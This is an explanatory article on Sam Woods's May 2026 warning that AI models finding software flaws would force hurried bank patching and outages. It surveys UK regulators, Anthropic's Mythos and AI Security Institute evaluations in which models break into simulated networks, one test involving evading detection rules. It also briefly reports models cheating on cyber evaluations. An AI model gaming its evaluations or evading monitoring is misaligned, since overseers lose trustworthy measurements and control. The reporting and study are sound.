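# Sam Woods's May 2026 warning that advanced AI models would disrupt UK finance

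## The regulators, the banks' duties and the AI models of spring 2026

On 11 May 2026 Sam Woods, then chief executive of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises Britain's banks, warned that it was "reasonable to expect quite significant disruption" to the financial sector from the newest AI models. Seers (2026) reported his reasoning in *Britain's bank regulator expects 'quite significant disruption' from latest AI models*. Woods argued that the models are getting better at finding software flaws, that banks must therefore repair their systems quickly, and that such repairs are the main cause of outages.

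### Who supervises what

The PRA is part of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, and was created in the regulatory reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It supervises around 1,292 banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and major investment firms, according to the Bank's *We are the Prudential Regulation Authority*. "Prudential" means that its main concern is whether those firms are safe and sound, so it makes them hold enough capital and control their risks. Computer failures matter to the PRA because a bank that cannot make payments loses money and, if the failure lasts or spreads, may also lose its depositors' confidence. In a 2025 speech, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee described how a widespread incident could lead customers to withdraw their money quickly and put pressure on banks' cash.

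The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is a separate regulator that protects consumers, guards the integrity of markets and promotes competition. A large bank answers to both the FCA and the PRA. If the bank's app goes down for a day, the FCA examines how badly customers were affected, while the PRA examines whether the outage endangered the bank or the wider financial system. The Bank of England itself supervises the infrastructure that connects financial firms, such as payment systems and clearing houses, and its Financial Policy Committee watches for risks to the system as a whole.

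HM Treasury, the finance ministry, makes policy for the sector but does not supervise individual banks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, does not supervise them either. It advises organisations of every kind and has no special remit over finance.

All of these bodies meet the industry in the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank co-chairs with UK Finance, the banks' trade association. According to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*, CMORG's members include the chief executives of the UK's eight largest banks, four providers of financial infrastructure and two insurers. CMORG is a forum that cannot make rules, and it mainly deals with problems that would hit many firms at once. In 2024, for example, it ran an exercise in which the sector rehearsed a total shutdown and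 restart after a major infrastructure failure (Bank of England, 2024).

Woods had been the PRA's executive director of insurance before he became its head on 1 July 2016. As head, he was also a deputy governor of the Bank and sat on the Financial Policy Committee and the FCA's board. His second term ended on 30 June 2026, seven weeks after his warning. The government had announced his successor on 27 February, in *Braddick to take the helm at the UK’s banking watchdog*. Katharine Braddick, who came from Barclays and had earlier run financial services policy at the Treasury, began a five-year term on 1 July 2026.

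Braddick (2026) had raised related concerns before Woods, who was leaving office, gave his warning. On 2 April, five days before the AI company Anthropic announced the model that prompted the alarm, Braddick gave MPs a written list of the main risks to the firms that the PRA supervises, in *Treasury Committee Pre-Appointment Hearing*. The list included cyber threats and many firms' dependence on a few suppliers, and Braddick thought the pace of technological change was making both worse.

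### Flaws, patches and outages

Suppose a bank's payment system receives its instructions as files and reads them with a library, a piece of ready-made code that a few volunteers maintain and thousands of other companies also use. The library contains a mistake that makes the program write data to the wrong part of the computer's memory when a file gives a false length for one of its fields. This mistake is a vulnerability. It can remain harmless for years because no honest customer sends such a file.

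Then somebody notices the flaw and builds an exploit, a file that crashes the payment system or makes it run commands the sender chooses. When the volunteers hear of the problem, they write a patch, a few lines of code that check the length properly, and publish a new version of the library.

At this point the bank is still exposed. Its staff have to find out which of their systems contain the library, which is often harder than it sounds, then test the new version, install it and restart the system. If the new version handles an old type of file slightly differently and staff miss this in testing, wages may not go out that afternoon. The bank would then have an outage, a period in which a service is unavailable or badly degraded, caused by the update rather than an attack.

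Banks can avoid this by installing patches slowly, but delay is also risky. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Security* (2021), most cyber security incidents come from attackers using publicly known flaws, often as soon as those flaws become known. Criminals, as well as customers, learn about new patches. Each time a patch arrives, a bank's technology staff therefore have to weigh the risk of installing it quickly against the risk of waiting. Woods's argument is about how that choice changes when many more patches arrive and banks have less time in which they can safely wait.

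### The rules on operational resilience

By May 2026, British banks already had to follow rules on operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption to its important services. The rules took effect on 31 March 2022. The PRA, the FCA and the Bank designed them together, and Woods was one of three officials who signed the foreword to their joint paper, the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021). The regulators assumed that disruptions will occur and will sometimes stop firms from providing their services. They thought many firms did not plan on that basis and so would cope badly when disruption came.

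A firm begins by listing its important business services, which are services it provides to outsiders and whose failure could threaten the firm's safety or, for the larger firms, the stability of the UK financial system. For insurers, the PRA also includes services whose failure could threaten the protection of policyholders. The FCA adds any service whose failure could cause customers "intolerable" harm. In its supervisory statement SS1/21, the PRA expects the list to be fairly short. Internal functions such as payroll do not count by themselves, but a firm must make them resilient where an important service depends on them.

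For each service, the firm then sets an impact tolerance, which is the longest disruption it may allow. The tolerance must include a length of time, and the firm can add other measures, such as the number of payments held up. To set it, managers consider what damage an outage of a given length would cause, then repeat the exercise for longer outages. If they judge that five days without the service would put UK financial stability at risk, the tolerance must fall within those five days.

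A firm with two regulators may set two limits on how long a disruption can last. The PRA gives the example of a custodian, a company that holds securities for investors. The FCA is concerned that customers cannot settle their trades after six hours of disruption, while the PRA is concerned that after eight hours the damage to the custodian's reputation threatens the company itself. The custodian can concentrate on the six-hour limit if it can show that it has also considered the eight-hour one.

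The firm then maps the people, processes, technology, buildings and information behind each service, including whatever its suppliers provide. It stays responsible when a supplier fails. In the payment library example, the bank could not excuse a long outage by pointing out that volunteers wrote the faulty update. The authorities have since begun to directly oversee some suppliers whose failure could threaten the whole system, but the FCA says this does not reduce the banks' responsibility.

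Finally, the firm tests whether it could stay within its tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The exercise assumes something has already gone wrong, so the PRA wants the tests to focus on recovery. It also wants firms to include some scenarios they expect to fail, so that managers learn where the limits are. Boards must approve the list of services, the tolerances and a written self-assessment.

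Firms had until 31 March 2025, more than thirteen months before Woods spoke, to show that they could stay within their tolerances. The Financial Policy Committee has also set its own tolerance for critical payments such as wages. It says banks should complete these payments by their due date, even in a severe but plausible scenario, and should limit the effect on households and businesses where they cannot.

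This gives quite a lot of protection if the trouble Woods had in mind comes as one long failure. I would argue from the text of SS1/21 that it gives rather less against many short ones.

The PRA tells firms to set each tolerance for a single disruption and to ignore how often disruptions are likely to happen. A bank with a one-day tolerance for payments could therefore have ten two-hour outages in a month, each after a hurried patch, and stay within its limit, even though its customers would call that significant disruption.

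In SS1/21, the PRA accepts that rapid technological change may be a reason for a firm to miss its tolerance, because resilience takes time to build. It also does not count a service running on unreliable data as within tolerance, so a bank that doubts its records after a bad update may do less harm by suspending the service than by keeping it going.

### Mythos and the first official reaction

The Financial Policy Committee had already noted in April 2025, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), that AI might strengthen banks' defences but could also help criminals attack the financial system. The other three areas of concern were the use of AI in lending and insurance decisions, its use in trading, and reliance on a small number of AI suppliers. At that stage, the committee mostly planned to monitor these risks.

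On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview (Mythos), a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The company said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It instead gave access to eleven named partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) later put the initial group at roughly 50. All eleven named partners were American, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among them.

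Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because the skill that makes it useful to defenders would make it just as useful to attackers. The company had already used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about. It wanted the people who maintain widely used software to find and fix such flaws before models of similar ability spread. It also lacked safeguards good enough to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to test new ones on a less risky model first. Nolan (2026) reported for *Fortune* that the company feared Mythos would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

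Financial officials took the company's description of its model seriously, even though an AI company has an interest in making its product sound formidable. On the day of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of Wall Street banks in Washington to make sure they knew of the risk and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

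JPMorganChase was among the named partners, but no British bank was. British banks ran the operating systems and browsers in which Mythos was finding flaws, and would have to install the patches. Retail Banker International noted that by May Anthropic was preparing to extend access to banks in Europe and the UK.

On Sunday 12 April, Reuters (2026), relaying a *Financial Times* report, said officials from the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were in urgent talks with the NCSC about what weaknesses Anthropic's Mythos model might expose in critical IT systems. The regulators were also talking to major banks, and expected to brief banks, insurers and exchanges on the risks. The report relied on two unnamed sources, and the Bank, the FCA and the NCSC declined to comment. The next day, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) added that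 CMORG and its AI Taskforce were due to discuss Mythos within two weeks. CMORG met on 22 April and afterwards declared the sector "prepared", as Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported.

At the request of the governor of the Bank of England, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board on the weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's cyber defences, according to the law firm CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). The Board is an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators.

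Most of this early alarm was about attacks, but on 1 May the NCSC warned about the work of fixing software. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI exposes flaws that have built up in software over decades. He attributed the backlog to years of putting short-term gains ahead of resilient products. The warning applied to every organisation that runs software, and The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* brought it to readers outside the security trade. Ten days later Woods raised the same concern about the banks.

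## What Woods said on 11 May 2026 and how it was reported

Woods gave his warning at UK Finance's Growth Delivery Summit on Monday 11 May. That day, UK Finance also launched a report with nine priorities for getting the financial sector to lend and invest more. The first was to reduce the capital that banks must hold. The other speakers included Treasury minister Lucy Rigby, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi and London Stock Exchange head Julia Hoggett.

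UK Finance, the trade association hosting Woods, published its own speech. In it, the association asked the PRA and the Financial Policy Committee to lower individual banks' capital requirements, and complained of almost twenty years of caution and growing regulation. It did not raise the problem Woods described, and mentioned AI only as a tool against crime. HSBC uses AI to look for unusual patterns in customers' transactions, and Metro Bank's customers can send a photo of a suspicious letter or message to an AI service that helps them judge whether it is a scam.

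No transcript of Woods's remarks seems to be public, and it is unclear whether anyone recorded them. We know of them only from one three-sentence Reuters dispatch by Seers.

### Quotation and paraphrase

Seers put only two phrases in quotation marks: "reasonable to expect quite significant disruption", referring to financial services, and "the main driver of outages". The rest is the reporter's summary, including the models' growing ability to find vulnerabilities, the need for banks to patch them quickly, and the names of the two AI models given as examples. The summary also covers the advice that firms should improve their basic cyber hygiene and respond faster, and that AI-driven defences would become more important.

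We have too little information to tell whether Woods named the models or Seers added them to help readers. We also don't know what period Woods had in mind, how long the outages might last, or whether they would hit one bank at a time or many at once. The phrase "quite significant" is ambiguous too. In British English it usually means "fairly significant", but some speakers use "quite" for emphasis. The dispatch's headline was a little firmer than the quotation, because it reported that the regulator expected disruption, while Woods said that it was reasonable to expect it.

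### The argument in steps

Put in order, the reported reasoning runs like this:

1. The newest AI models are getting better at finding vulnerabilities in software.
2. Banks therefore have to patch their systems at speed.
3. Patching is the main driver of outages in the financial system.
4. So it is reasonable to expect quite significant disruption.

None of these steps involves a successful attack. Criminals matter to the argument only because banks have to patch quickly to keep them out. A bank that could safely take six months over each patch would have much less to worry about. On Woods's reasoning, even if every British bank installed every patch in time and no criminal got in, customers could still find their banking app down because the bank broke it while patching it. Successful attacks would add to the disruption.

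The conclusion does not quite follow from the first three steps. Step 3 is about what causes outages now, and a cause can account for most outages while outages remain rare. The forecast depends on how many patches banks install and how often a patch goes wrong. In an invented example, a bank installs 1,000 patches a year and one in 500 causes an outage, so it has two such outages a year. If AI triples the number of patches and hurried testing doubles the failure rate, the bank has twelve. If it instead responds to the extra patches by automating its tests, and this halves the original failure rate, it has three, and few customers would notice the difference.

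Woods's argument therefore also assumes that the number of urgent patches will grow faster than banks' ability to apply them. That seems plausible to me over a few months, but much less certain over several years. Later sections cover the evidence on how fast AI finds flaws and how often repairs go wrong.

### How the coverage changed the point

Some readers missed the third step, which is the most unusual part of the warning. The confusion began with an ambiguous sentence in the Reuters report. Seers wrote of "the requirement for banks to patch these", meaning the vulnerabilities, and then added the words about the main driver of outages between dashes. Those words could refer to either the patching or the vulnerabilities.

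Business Today's *UK regulator flags risks from powerful AI models disruptioning finance sector* (2026) took Woods's words the second way, reporting that banks must patch quickly because unresolved flaws are one of the biggest causes of outages. This reverses his point by presenting patching as the cure for outages and the hurry to patch as a good thing. Retail Banker International took the words the first way and reported that Woods described the patching work as the main driver.

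Retail Banker International's reading is almost certainly right. Seers listed the need to patch at speed among Woods's reasons for expecting disruption, but if unrepaired flaws caused the outages, fast patching would be a reason to expect less disruption. An unrepaired flaw, like the one in the payment library, also disrupts no services until something triggers it. However, the argument depends on one ambiguous sentence, and a transcript would settle the question.

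Reuters reported, under a dateline of Monday 11 May, that Woods spoke "on Wednesday", but UK Finance's notice of the event and the date on its speech both confirm the Monday. Business Today published its account on 12 May, which may have added to the confusion, because Woods gave a different speech that day at Bayes Business School in London. In that lecture, *Clinical supervision* (Woods, 2026), he compared bank supervisors to doctors and wondered whether supervision should become a formal profession. He mentioned AI once, alongside quantum computing, in a list of subjects that supervisors will have to learn. The published text of the lecture does not include the warning or mention Mythos, patches or outages.

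### Which OpenAI model?

The Reuters dispatch gave two examples of the latest models, Anthropic's Mythos and "ChatGPT 5.5 Instant". The second is an odd choice, because Instant is the more everyday of two recent models with similar names from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, is a safety report on its new model for complex work such as writing code. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), published on 5 May, six days before Woods spoke, announced a new default model for all ChatGPT users. The company described Instant as a "daily driver" for hundreds of millions of people, with clearer and more concise answers.

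According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Instant was the first model in the Instant series that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that label to models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. But the company called Instant "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than GPT-5.5, mainly because it did poorly on long tasks.

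In one test of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Instant, OpenAI asked each model to break into 13 simulated computer networks and reach a goal in each, such as stealing a key or changing who has access to a system. Each model had 16 tries per network, and one success counted as a pass. GPT-5.5 passed 12 of the 13 and Instant passed 10. The two that only GPT-5.5 passed involved finding a permitted channel for controlling a machine after breaking in, and learning a network's detection rules in order to evade them. OpenAI gave Instant more time to reason than ordinary users get, so the version in ChatGPT was probably weaker still. The simulated networks had no defenders to notice and stop an intruder, so a pass does not mean either model could have broken into a well-guarded bank.

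GPT-5.5 would therefore have been the better example. The authorities used it four days later, in a joint statement on 15 May that MLex's *UK financial services firms warned of frontier AI cyber risks* (2026) summarised as being about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Either Woods or Seers may have chosen Instant because it was the newest name. Retail Banker International and Business Today both repeated the reference to Instant, and Business Today added that it was already a concern worldwide.

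The slip barely weakens the argument, which is about what the best models can do, but it could mislead readers about who can use them. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could use Instant, while Anthropic was limiting Mythos to a few dozen organisations.

### Could the banks be "prepared" and still face disruption?

CMORG's statement of 22 April, nineteen days before the summit, had been calmer. According to James, also writing for Reuters, the group's co-chairs said after the meeting that the industry "is prepared for these developments" and for emerging cyber risks more broadly. The co-chairs were the Bank, where Woods was a deputy governor, and UK Finance, which held the event where he gave his warning.

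The co-chairs said firms would need to keep working on effective practices, including using AI in their defences, and to explore ways of automating their response to problems. They also pointed firms to guidance from the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an international body through which financial firms share warnings about cyber threats. CMORG planned to meet again in early May with a wider group of firms, and on 14 May it held a webinar about reducing the risks from frontier AI. The FCA later recommended the webinar to the firms it regulates.

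The April statement and the May warning are consistent if "prepared" means that banks know about the problem, have plans for it and can restore their services after a failure. The operational resilience rules assume that even a well-prepared bank can have an outage. But if "prepared" means that banks could handle a large number of urgent patches without much trouble for customers, Woods was contradicting the April statement. As James reported it, that statement included no measure of preparedness that would show which meaning applied.

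Later events count against the stronger meaning of "prepared". On 29 May, more than five weeks after the statement, British banks still could not use Mythos to check their own systems, according to an interview with the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, covered in Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026). Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, and Bailey thought the company's dealings with the US administration were behind the delay. In early June, CMORG published guidance telling firms that they may have to fix flaws in days rather than weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). The industry still had to make that change, so it had not finished preparing in April. "Prepared" fairly described the banks' plans for recovering from trouble but overstated how fast they could patch.

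A body co-chaired by the central bank could frighten depositors by calling the banks unready, so it also had a reason to sound confident. Woods had the same reason for caution in May, which makes his blunt warning more significant.

### The earlier remark about an AI bubble

Woods had already raised AI as a risk on 22 October 2025 in *Acclimatised* (Woods, 2025), his tenth and last annual speech at Mansion House, the official residence of the Lord Mayor of London. He listed "the risk of an AI bubble" among the worries within financial services. The others were opaque lending by companies that are not banks, cracks in the American credit market, and life insurers' reliance on too few reinsurers.

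The bubble described in the October warning is a different danger from the one Woods described in May. In a bubble, investors pay too much for AI companies and lose money when prices fall, and lenders to those companies or investors may lose money too. Prices typically fall when a technology earns less than people hoped. In May, Woods was worried that AI would work very well, at least at finding flaws. Both dangers can exist at once, since a model can be excellent at reading code while the company that makes it is overpriced, but evidence of a bubble does not support the May warning.

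Another sentence in the Mansion House speech comes closer to the May warning. Woods said that new technologies, "if not well governed and controlled", could cause "significant disruptions", the same noun as in May. But in October he described disruption only as a possibility that depended on poor control, and he gave it one sentence in a speech that was mostly cheerful about the strength of British banks. The sharpest warning that evening was about a proposal to leave government bonds out of one of the main limits on bank borrowing.

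By May, it was reasonable to expect disruption, and it could come from banks repairing their systems promptly, as regulators wanted. Woods was still concerned after the summit. National Technology News' *AI-driven cyber threats top banking risks, says PRA chief* summarised a 4 June interview in which he put the weaknesses that AI was exposing in banks' systems at the "top of the list" of unresolved problems.

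## How AI models speed up the search for software flaws

Woods's argument starts from the claim that the newest AI models are getting better at finding vulnerabilities. By May 2026 good evidence supported this, though much of it came from the company that makes Mythos and very little was about banks.

### How a model searches

A chatbot can point to a suspicious line of code, but it cannot check whether the suspicion is right. An agent, which is a model connected to tools, can check by opening files, running programs and acting on the results over many steps without a person directing each one.

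In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they used Mythos as an agent. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where the program might fail, and runs it to test the guess. If the program doesn't fail, the model revises the guess or tries elsewhere. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a fault, with a demonstration that others can repeat. Another copy of the model reads the report and filters out faults too obscure to matter.

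The testing matters because language models often state mistakes confidently. A standard checking tool can reliably show whether an error in how a program uses memory, like the one in the payment library, is real, which is partly why Anthropic concentrated on such errors. Its researchers sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. A mistake in a bank's own rules, such as one that lets a customer see somebody else's account, is harder to confirm automatically because the program runs normally while doing the wrong thing.

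Developers already had automatic tools such as fuzzers, which run a program on millions of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzers work poorly when only one very unusual input triggers a flaw. Researchers had fuzzed FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, so heavily that whole papers discuss how to do it, but Mythos still found a 16-year-old flaw in it. A model can read the code and find an odd case that random inputs almost never reach.

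The search is also cheap. The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues described had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an outsider crash the machine. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of the whole search is a fairer figure. That was under $20,000 for a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings.

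AI models also reduce the skill needed to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. They were engineers at an AI company, though, so this is weaker evidence about what an ordinary criminal could do.

Criminals can use the same search as developers, which is why Anthropic restricted Mythos. The company says it did not train the model specifically to find flaws. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at writing patches. It would therefore be hard to build an AI model that was excellent at programming but bad at finding flaws.

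Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, because developers can check code before releasing it. They accept that attackers may have the advantage at first. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, was more pessimistic in September, arguing that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A bank that let an agent experiment on its live payment system might cause the outage it wanted to prevent, which a criminal would not have to worry about. Defenders can instead work on a copy, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did when it spent two weeks using AI models to search a test version of its own research platform. It found and fixed a mistake that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

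### What the tests had found by May 2026

Anthropic tested Mythos against Opus 4.6, a model only a few months older, by asking each to write working exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, all since patched. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times and got partway in another 29. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which limits what an attacker can reach after breaking in, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over a user's computer.

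Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The models had one try at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters a program, and Anthropic graded the worst crash they caused from one to five. A five meant complete control over what the program did next. Opus 4.6's highest score was a three, which it reached once. Mythos scored a five on ten fully patched programs. That is a small share of the 7,000 entry points, but developers had already tested these projects heavily with fuzzers, tools that feed a program random or malformed data to find flaws.

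On 22 May, eleven days after Woods spoke, Anthropic published a check of Mythos's findings. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% of them real, but 62.4% both real and as serious as the model had rated them. Agreement was higher in an April sample of 198 reports, in which reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time.

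Anthropic's partners also reported good results. The internet company Cloudflare considered the model's rate of false alarms better than human testers'. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier release with Opus 4.6. Anthropic chose which partners' experiences to publish, so these are probably among the better ones.

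AISI, which does not sell models, also found a large improvement. It published its first results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In some of the tests, a model had to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs.

AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on another network, Cooling Tower, which was designed to test attacks on industrial equipment. Mythos got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment.

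AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of Mythos solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in three of ten, the same as the April version of Mythos. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be due to chance. Still, by that spring two companies had models that could sometimes carry out the whole attack.

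AISI measured progress by the longest tasks a model could complete with 80% reliability, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes. In February AISI estimated that the length models could manage had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did better than the trend predicted. Mythos solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more of expert work, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process.

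With only six long tasks, AISI could not tell whether progress had sped up permanently. Lyptus Research tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two estimates are close enough that the general pace seems fairly certain, though the exact figure is not. Individual scores deserve more caution because AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

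AISI's simulated networks were easier to attack than a well-run bank's. They had fewer security tools and no staff watching for intruders, and models started with access to the network and were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended organisations, but could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

This limitation matters less to Woods's argument than it might seem. Anyone can download open-source code and search it on their own computer, where no bank's security staff will notice. If someone finds a flaw, the developers issue a patch, and the bank has to install it however good its own security is.

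### Why banks are exposed

Banks use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else. They also rely on open-source components, often ones they did not choose directly because a supplier built them into a product. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. Anthropic said the flaw, now patched, would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine to customers. Customers could have been robbed this way even if their bank had made no mistakes.

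Shared suppliers add to the problem. If ten banks use the same product, one flaw can expose all ten, and all will need the patch at the same time. A bad patch could then disrupt several banks at once, which would worry a regulator more than a series of separate failures.

Banks have probably fixed most of the common mistakes in a program that has handled accounts for 30 years. But the flaws found in OpenBSD and FFmpeg show that rare mistakes can remain after decades of use and expert attention. A bank may also have since connected the old program to websites and apps that its programmers didn't anticipate. Fixing the code is also slower and riskier if few of the current staff understand it.

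Some old software no longer receives patches from its vendor. A bank that learns of a flaw in such software has to isolate the system, pay for a special repair or replace the software, and each of these can interrupt a service. Carlini and colleagues advised companies to plan for such cases, including flaws in products that they had acquired by buying the developer and no longer supported.

The NCSC has made a similar complaint about the country as a whole. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*), and the agency blamed "tech on the cheap" (NCSC, 2026, *Cyber chief*). Neither criticism was aimed specifically at banks, which may well spend more on security than most organisations.

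There is little evidence from inside financial firms. Anthropic's May update included one example from a bank, where Mythos helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account. This shows that the model can be useful to a bank, but the fraud did not involve a flaw in the bank's software. British banks still had no access to Mythos at that point, so they could not have supplied better evidence.

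The argument that banks are exposed therefore applies mainly to software that other organisations also use. It is weaker for banks' own private programs, because outsiders usually cannot get the code. Mythos can analyse some programs without the source code, but an attacker would still need a copy of the program. A bank with a good model can search its own code, which gives it an initial advantage over attackers.

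### The sceptics' case

On the day Woods spoke, Stenberg (2026), who maintains the open-source data transfer tool curl, published an unimpressed account of Mythos titled *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. He stressed that the model had found just one vulnerability. Of the five it reported, three were false alarms and one was a bug that did not affect security, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

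A community effort later uncovered 18 more flaws in curl, one of them 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Mythos had evidently missed some flaws, though all 18 were of low or medium severity. After a different AI scan, Stenberg complained in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that AI tends to report problems no user has ever run into, and he considered leaving the project because the findings were so trivial.

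Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than nine in ten of the model's checked findings were real. About five months after the launch, Anthropic's public list contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is limited evidence against the claim, because most findings on the list had not reached either outcome. About 9% of the total had been withdrawn, which suggests that some mistakes get through Anthropic's checks, although the company had also sent some reports unchecked when maintainers asked for them.

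Garrity's figures on severity are more damaging to Woods's argument, which depends on the flaws being urgent. Of the flaws rated by both Anthropic's model and the software's maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but they also know how people use it. If the maintainers are right, banks can safely take longer to install many of the patches that the model would rate as urgent.

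Other critics objected to the secrecy. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust it. Anthropic has a decent reason to withhold details, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help criminals. It also published digital fingerprints of some reports, which let outsiders confirm later that it had the documents at the time, but not that the documents are correct. AISI's results are more reassuring here because they don't depend on Anthropic's word.

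Another objection is that Mythos's abilities were not unusual. The security company AISLE, which has its own system for finding flaws, gave some of Anthropic's showcase examples to small, cheap models that anyone can download. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that these models recovered much of the same analysis. Results varied widely between models. On the OpenBSD flaw, one open model identified the problem and proposed roughly the real patch, while another classified the code as sound, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

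The essay *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* replied that AISLE had made the task much easier by showing the models which code to examine and hinting at what was wrong. Finding a flaw in a huge program is harder than recognising it in a short extract. Fort answered in the comments that the small-model tests were only toy experiments, and that AISLE's full system had found previously unknown flaws in heavily tested software, sometimes outdoing Mythos.

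Fort may be right, but that would strengthen Woods's case. If cheap models in a well-designed system can match Mythos, many more people can search for flaws, and Anthropic cannot stop them by restricting one model. Fort's objection weakens Anthropic's marketing, but not the claim that AI models speed up the search.

Sceptics also point out that turning a flaw into a usable exploit is hard, as Anthropic's own examples show. The FFmpeg flaw would be hard to use for anything beyond causing a crash, and Mythos failed to build a working exploit for a flaw it found in the software that separates customers' virtual machines in the cloud. As late as November, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited in the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

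Banks usually have to patch a flaw before they know whether anyone can exploit it. The patch may help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, called the patch a roadmap to the bug. Carlini and colleagues say that turning a published flaw into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. In one of their examples, Mythos combined known Linux flaws into an exploit that gave full control of a machine. This took less than a day and cost less than $2,000.

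The best reason to expect a slower flow of patches is that people still have to confirm the model's findings, judge how much they matter and write repairs that don't break anything else. By May, some maintainers were so overloaded that they had asked Anthropic to slow down. The delay gives banks fewer patches to install at a time, but it also leaves known flaws open for longer. It will shrink if AI also gets better at checking and repairing code.

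### Where capability stood in late 2026

Newer models have overtaken both of the models that Woods reportedly named in his warning. On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its attempts that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

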